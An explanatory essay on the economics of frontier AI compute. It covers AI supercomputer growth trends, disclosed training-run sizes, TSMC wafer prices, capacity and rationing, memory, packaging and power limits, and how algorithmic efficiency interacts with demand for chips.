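When several of these grow at once, their growth rates multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured the trends in 57 large clusters of AI chips, each of which ranked among the world's ten fastest when it started operating, between 2019 and early 2025.

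| Measure | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips in a cluster | 1.6× |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 1.6× |
| 16-bit speed of the cluster | 2.5× |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9× |
| Power needed | 2.0× |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4× |

Speed grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 32% more speed each year. With longer runs included, the compute available for one run grew about 3.5-fold a year (1.9 × 1.32 × 1.4). The speed of company-owned clusters, measured in each chip's fastest number format, tripled every year, so the compute available for one run on them grew 4.2-fold a year (3 × 1.4).

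Epoch AI gives a higher figure for training runs. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. If Epoch AI calculated that cost by charging for hardware according to how long it was used, as Cottier and colleagues did, the cost already includes the effect of longer runs. These estimates imply that each dollar bought about 43% more training compute each year (5 ÷ 3.5), close to the 49% Epoch AI found for chips alone.

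Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the largest would last 16 months by 2030, which is longer than makes sense when better chips and algorithms arrive every year. Once runs stop getting longer, clusters will have to grow fivefold a year instead of 3.6-fold to keep training compute on Epoch AI's trend.

Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long either. Four more years at that rate would raise the cost of a $300 million training run 150-fold, to $45 billion. Hardware costs have grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that slower growth, starting from xAI's Colossus, a $7 billion cluster of 200,000 chips in March 2025. They projected that by June 2030 the leading cluster would cost about $200 billion and contain two million chips.

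So far the largest clusters have grown faster than that extrapolation. It projected the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for mid-2026, but Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, at 1.5 million. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year since March 2025, although the two estimates may not convert chips into H100s in the same way. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would slow growth from Colossus 2 onward to 2.2-fold a year.

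### How large current training runs are

AI developers normally keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed some information about its own. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

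A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for current hardware. Colossus 2 could finish it in about two days at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format. At the B200 prices used earlier, the run would cost about $30 million, and $45,000 wafers would add between $0.7 million and $4 million. Willison (2025) reported a similar figure from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

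The statement does not directly contradict Epoch AI's trend, which follows the largest models across the industry. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected only ten models above 10²⁶ operations for 2026. Most Claude models could fall below that threshold while the largest ones, and several from other companies, exceed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

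According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the low figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, so the figure isn't low because it leaves out that stage. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who had published some of the outside estimates, guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, half the earlier estimate. But Nesov thinks that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next large run.

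If outsiders have overestimated other companies' recent models too, training compute has grown more slowly than fivefold a year. If the estimates for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are three times too high, the true rate would be about 4.2-fold a year (5 ÷ 3^(1/6)). If the 2026 estimates are ten times too high, it would be 3.4-fold. Growth over the whole period would still be rapid, but errors this large could hide a sharp slowdown in the past year or two.

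### If price-performance grows more slowly

Suppose the growth of price-performance fell from 49% a year to 20% and stayed there for four years. A fixed budget would then buy about 2.4 times less compute than it would have done on the old trend:

(1.49 ÷ 1.20)⁴ ≈ 2.4

The length of this delay depends on how fast training compute grows for other reasons. The middle column shows how long compute takes to grow 2.4-fold under each trend. The last column shows the longer time the developer needs to catch up if the slowdown continues.

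| Growth of training compute before the slowdown | Delay at that growth rate | Delay if price-performance stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 6 to 7 months | 7 to 8 months |
| 3.5× a year | 8 months | 10 months |
| 2.5× a year | 11 months | 15 months |

Developers could avoid the delay by raising the annual growth factor of their spending by 24%, for example from 3.5 to 4.3. That would be hard to sustain, since even 3.5-fold annual growth soon leads to enormous sums.

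Expensive wafers would cause only a small part of such a slowdown, and most of it would come from the end of the gains from shorter number formats. If the B200's design stayed the same, $45,000 wafers would cause a one-time increase of 2 to 13% in the cost of a training run. This would delay progress by between five days and four weeks if training compute were growing fivefold a year, and by at most seven weeks if it were growing 2.5-fold. A14's higher density would remove most of this delay.

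### How fast TSMC can expand

TSMC plans to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026. 张 reports in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* that it had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion. UBS expects $90 billion that year, while Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion, followed by $98 billion in 2028. If Goldman Sachs is right, TSMC will spend about $245 billion in the three years from 2026, compared with $167 billion in the previous five.

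TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of the usual four or five. It told investors in October that it would build 13 factories in Taiwan for advanced processes and packaging over the next few years, and five or six more abroad. It has committed $265 billion to its Arizona site and sent a team to assess Texas.

The new factories for N3 matter most for accelerators in the next few years. According to 张, TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for N3:

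| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting N5 equipment to make N3 wafers, and expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Its total capacity has historically grown much more slowly, by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, and most new capacity will go to advanced processes (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

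More money can't speed up the growth of wafer supply much in the short run. TSMC announced the additional Tainan factory in October 2026, at least 14 months before it is due to start production, so a decision made now adds nothing to supply in 2027. Equipment is also scarce. TechSpot reports that ASML has warned it won't be able to build enough machines to meet demand through 2028. TSMC says the shortage means it has to plan far ahead with its suppliers.

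The shortage of EUV machines could matter far more than their price. SemiAnalysis estimates that one machine can support about 18,000 N3 wafers a year. Those wafers could become roughly 276,000 accelerators the size of a B200, worth $9.7 billion at $35,000 each, while the machine costs around $150 million. A factory also needs many other machines, and most of its wafers will not become accelerators, but the gap shows why chip designers care more about a late delivery than a more expensive one.

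AI accounts for much of the demand for this capacity, although TSMC does not report it separately. High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. The high-performance computing category also includes network chips and processors for servers and personal computers, so the share of AI accelerators must be lower. TSMC reports that AI agents are now increasing demand for ordinary processors too.

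### How many accelerators a wafer makes

The number of accelerators follows from the yields used earlier:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

For two 800 mm² dies per accelerator, a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 80%, one wafer makes about 15 accelerators (64 × 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 2). Larger packages and immature processes lower the number considerably:

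| Dies per accelerator | Die yield | Packaging yield | Accelerators per 1,000 wafers | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 18,200 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 15,400 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 49% | 80% | 12,500 | 8,000 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 7,700 | 13,000 |

Even a huge cluster needs a modest number of wafers. Pilz and colleagues project a cluster of two million chips in 2030, which would take about 130,000 wafers if each chip has two dies, or 260,000 if each has four. At $45,000 a wafer, that is $5.9 billion to $11.7 billion, or 3 to 6% of the cluster's $200 billion hardware cost.

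The 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell accelerators in Epoch AI's cost estimate would have needed about 290,000 to 330,000 wafers. TSMC's revenue from the N5 family in the third quarter of 2026 corresponds to at most 650,000 wafers at $20,000 each, so the accelerators needed about half of that quarter's output, or slightly more. TSMC could make many more accelerators if it reallocated wafers from other products and if there were enough memory and packaging.

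How many more wafers the industry will need each year depends on chip design. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Rubin arrived two years after the B200 with 3.5 times the FP4 training speed from the same number of dies. If speed per wafer keeps growing at that rate, sustaining the growth in computing power would take 34% more wafers each year, or about three times as many after four years. If speed per wafer grows only as fast as ordinary arithmetic speed did between the two chips, the number of wafers would have to almost double every year, reaching 15 times the present level after four years. TSMC's plans might provide for a threefold increase, especially if AI takes wafers from other products, but a fifteenfold increase looks unachievable.

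Training also competes with other uses of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s. A run of 10²⁷ operations in a 16-bit format would occupy 1.4% of it for 100 days. If training runs grow fivefold a year and the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles annually and reaches 23% after four years. If the first run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations instead, the share would reach 7%.

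No single developer has had access to 23% of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, across research, training and serving customers. The total supply of chips could therefore limit fivefold growth around 2030, whatever a wafer costs. Developers have some room for larger training runs before then. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company clusters had consistently been about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

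### Memory, packaging and electricity

Logic dies can't be used without enough HBM. Each B200 has 192 GB, made up of 64 memory dies of 3 GB each. A logic wafer provides enough dies for 19 packages, counting those that later fail, so it needs about 1,230 memory dies. At roughly 520 dies per memory wafer, that is 2.4 memory wafers for each logic wafer. The B300's 288 GB raises the number to 3.5, and failed memory dies raise it further. Forecasts for 2027 have HBM prices rising by about 50% or more, compared with 5 to 30% for TSMC's advanced wafers. This suggests that memory is at least as scarce as advanced logic wafers, though memory makers are also more willing to charge whatever the market will pay.

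Packaging becomes harder as accelerators grow. CoWoS builds the shared base for each package on a round wafer, which has room for about twelve square bases the size of five reticles each, but only three the size of fourteen. The usable area falls by 30%, from 60 reticles to 42. TSMC is developing a successor, CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels and should waste less space. Some of the 13 factories planned in Taiwan will do packaging, so TSMC treats this as a limit it can remove by building more factories.

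Electricity is harder for the chip industry to provide. At the power use assumed earlier, the accelerators from one wafer need about 30 kilowatts, including cooling. If a factory made 50,000 wafers a month, all for accelerators, its output would require 18 gigawatts of new supply every year. Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

Pilz and colleagues expected power, rather than chips or money, to be the main limit by 2030, when the leading cluster would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies could get around this by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have done.

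TSMC gives a different account of the market in 2026. It sent its own staff to check the progress of American data centres and their electricity supply, and concluded that cloud companies were well prepared. 박 reports that even after allowing for power and customers' finances, TSMC expected demand to exceed supply, and the shortage to get worse in 2027. But 郑 reports that Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

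TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, and it spoke on a day when Asian chip shares were falling over fears about AI spending. However, it would also lose more than almost anyone from building unneeded factories. Its view is good evidence that chips are a tighter limit than electricity in 2027. It is much weaker evidence about 2030, when today's new factories will be running and data centres will need several times as much power.

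### How TSMC divides a scarce supply

TSMC could end the shortage by raising prices until some customers stopped buying. Instead, it rations wafers at prices well below what the largest customers could afford. One wafer yields about $540,000 worth of B200s at $35,000 each. After all production costs, Nvidia makes about $440,000 in gross profit. If Nvidia had spare memory and packaging, it would still profit from an extra wafer priced at several times $45,000.

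Rationing gives TSMC other ways to choose between customers. TechSpot relayed a report that TSMC now considers a customer's finances and the progress of its data centres when allocating capacity. TSMC reportedly bases its new credit limits on the customer's past defaults, position in its industry and business outlook. These details come from unnamed industry sources through the Chinese site 快科技, but TSMC has confirmed that it examines customers' finances and construction sites when it plans capacity.

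Makers of cheap chips are likely to drop out first as wafer prices rise. Taiwanese design firms told suppliers and customers that they could not absorb the full price increases for 2027, which could cut their gross margins by 4 to 5 percentage points. Some are prepared to drop products or leave markets and use their wafers for more valuable chips. Most of these firms use older processes, so few N3 or N2 wafers become available directly when they leave.

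Phone makers compete with AI companies for wafers on advanced nodes. A 100 mm² phone chip costs about $50 to make on a $30,000 wafer and $75 on a $45,000 one. The extra $25 matters little in an expensive phone but a lot in a cheap one. If such a chip sold for $100, a wafer of them would bring in $60,000, a ninth as much as a wafer of B200s. Apple can still get wafers because it orders early and in large volumes. Makers of cheaper phones will probably stay on older nodes for longer.

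For AI companies, cash may matter more than the wafer price. A start-up that wanted 50,000 large accelerators would need about 3,300 wafers, which would cost $146 million at $45,000 each. It would have to pay the amount above its credit limit in cash, months before it could sell anything. Cloud companies that rely on borrowing are exposed too. When TSMC reported its results in October, the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia accelerators, had just fallen sharply. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can pay from their own profits.

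Universities and governments had fallen behind companies before the shortage. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The fastest public system, El Capitan in California, cost about $600 million and was 22% as fast as Colossus. Frontier developers would be among the last to go without, since they or their cloud partners can outbid nearly everyone else.

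### Whether expensive wafers slow frontier training

The rise in wafer prices is unlikely to slow frontier training by making compute unaffordable. Wafers make up 1.5% of the cost of a training run on B200s, and would make up only a few percent even at $45,000 each. A developer whose budget grows several-fold a year could cover the increase with a few weeks' growth. On in-house chips, whose cost depends more on the wafer price, a run would cost only 6 or 7% more if nobody adds a markup.

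Wafer prices matter little to cost next to developers' budgets and Nvidia's margins. If Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 fell from around 80% to 75%, the chip's price would drop by about a fifth, enough to pay for the $45,000 wafer several times over. But in 2026 a developer with enough money could not always buy more accelerators, and a larger budget for one company partly meant fewer chips for another.

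TSMC's recent behaviour supports the view that high wafer prices matter mainly as a sign of scarcity. The company charges a premium on orders above forecast, is adding capacity to a node it would normally have stopped expanding, and reportedly asks for cash from customers it once gave credit. Chen also links TSMC's growing bargaining power to its lead in both technology and manufacturing scale, which rivals can't quickly match.

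The base price of a wafer is still an imperfect sign of a shortage. Higher production costs would raise it somewhat even without a shortage, and during a shortage it rises too little because TSMC holds it down. The premium on extra orders is a better measure because it depends directly on how full the factories are. If new capacity caught up with demand in 2028, the premium should disappear first, while the base price of an A14 wafer might stay at $45,000. Someone who watched only the base price would then wrongly think the shortage was continuing.

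A wafer shortage has a much larger effect than a price increase. If a developer could get only half the accelerators it wanted, it would have half the compute, which would set it back about five months on a trend of fivefold growth a year. A 13% cost increase would set it back four weeks on the same trend. The developer could make up part of the shortage by training for longer or by moving chips from other work.

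### Better algorithms and the demand for compute

Developers can also reach a given capability with less compute by improving their algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a model that needed 10²⁷ operations one year would need 1.7 × 10²⁶ the next. At that rate, developers would make up for a 13% increase in the cost of a training run in less than four weeks, and for the 2.4-fold loss from slower price-performance gains in about six months.

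Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: 2.8-fold a year from Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that the compute needed halves every eight months; about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. It argues that these estimates measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, studied the cost of running models, which falls partly because developers train small models to imitate large ones.

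The post's author estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year, not counting the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Better training data and better use of particular hardware account for much of the remaining progress, and there is a limit to the gains from better hardware use. The author admits to having no experience of training language models, but one objection applies to any forecast of training costs. Switching to numbers with fewer bits can count both as a better algorithm and as a faster chip, so adding a high rate of algorithmic progress to Epoch AI's 49% for hardware may count that gain twice.

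A worked example gives a sense of scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a model called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The post attributes this 600-fold saving to four factors:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |

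Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost fell 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below the sixfold estimate, though GPT-2 is so small that it may be a poor guide to frontier models. Even at 1.9-fold a year, developers would offset a 13% cost increase in about ten weeks.

Anthropic's experience supports a faster rate for frontier models. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, so the example doesn't measure efficiency.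 It does show that a model can improve without a larger pretraining run.

Lower compute requirements do not necessarily reduce demand for wafers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that learns to train last year's model for a sixth of the cost usually spends the same budget on a better model, because its competitors have found similar savings. The savings can even make a large run more attractive, because many new algorithms help more as training compute grows (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In a hypothetical example, a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient.

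Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that 60 to 80% of overall AI progress comes from better algorithms, and lists compute for experiments among the things algorithmic progress depends on. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts take more compute than the final run. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of this research, even if training runs don't grow much. In that case, a developer might use additional accelerators to run more AI researchers and experiments, so its need for wafers would grow while its largest training run stayed the same size.

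Finally, cheaper AI attracts more users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. TSMC's customers nevertheless raised their orders over the same period, and TSMC gave the spread of agents as one reason.
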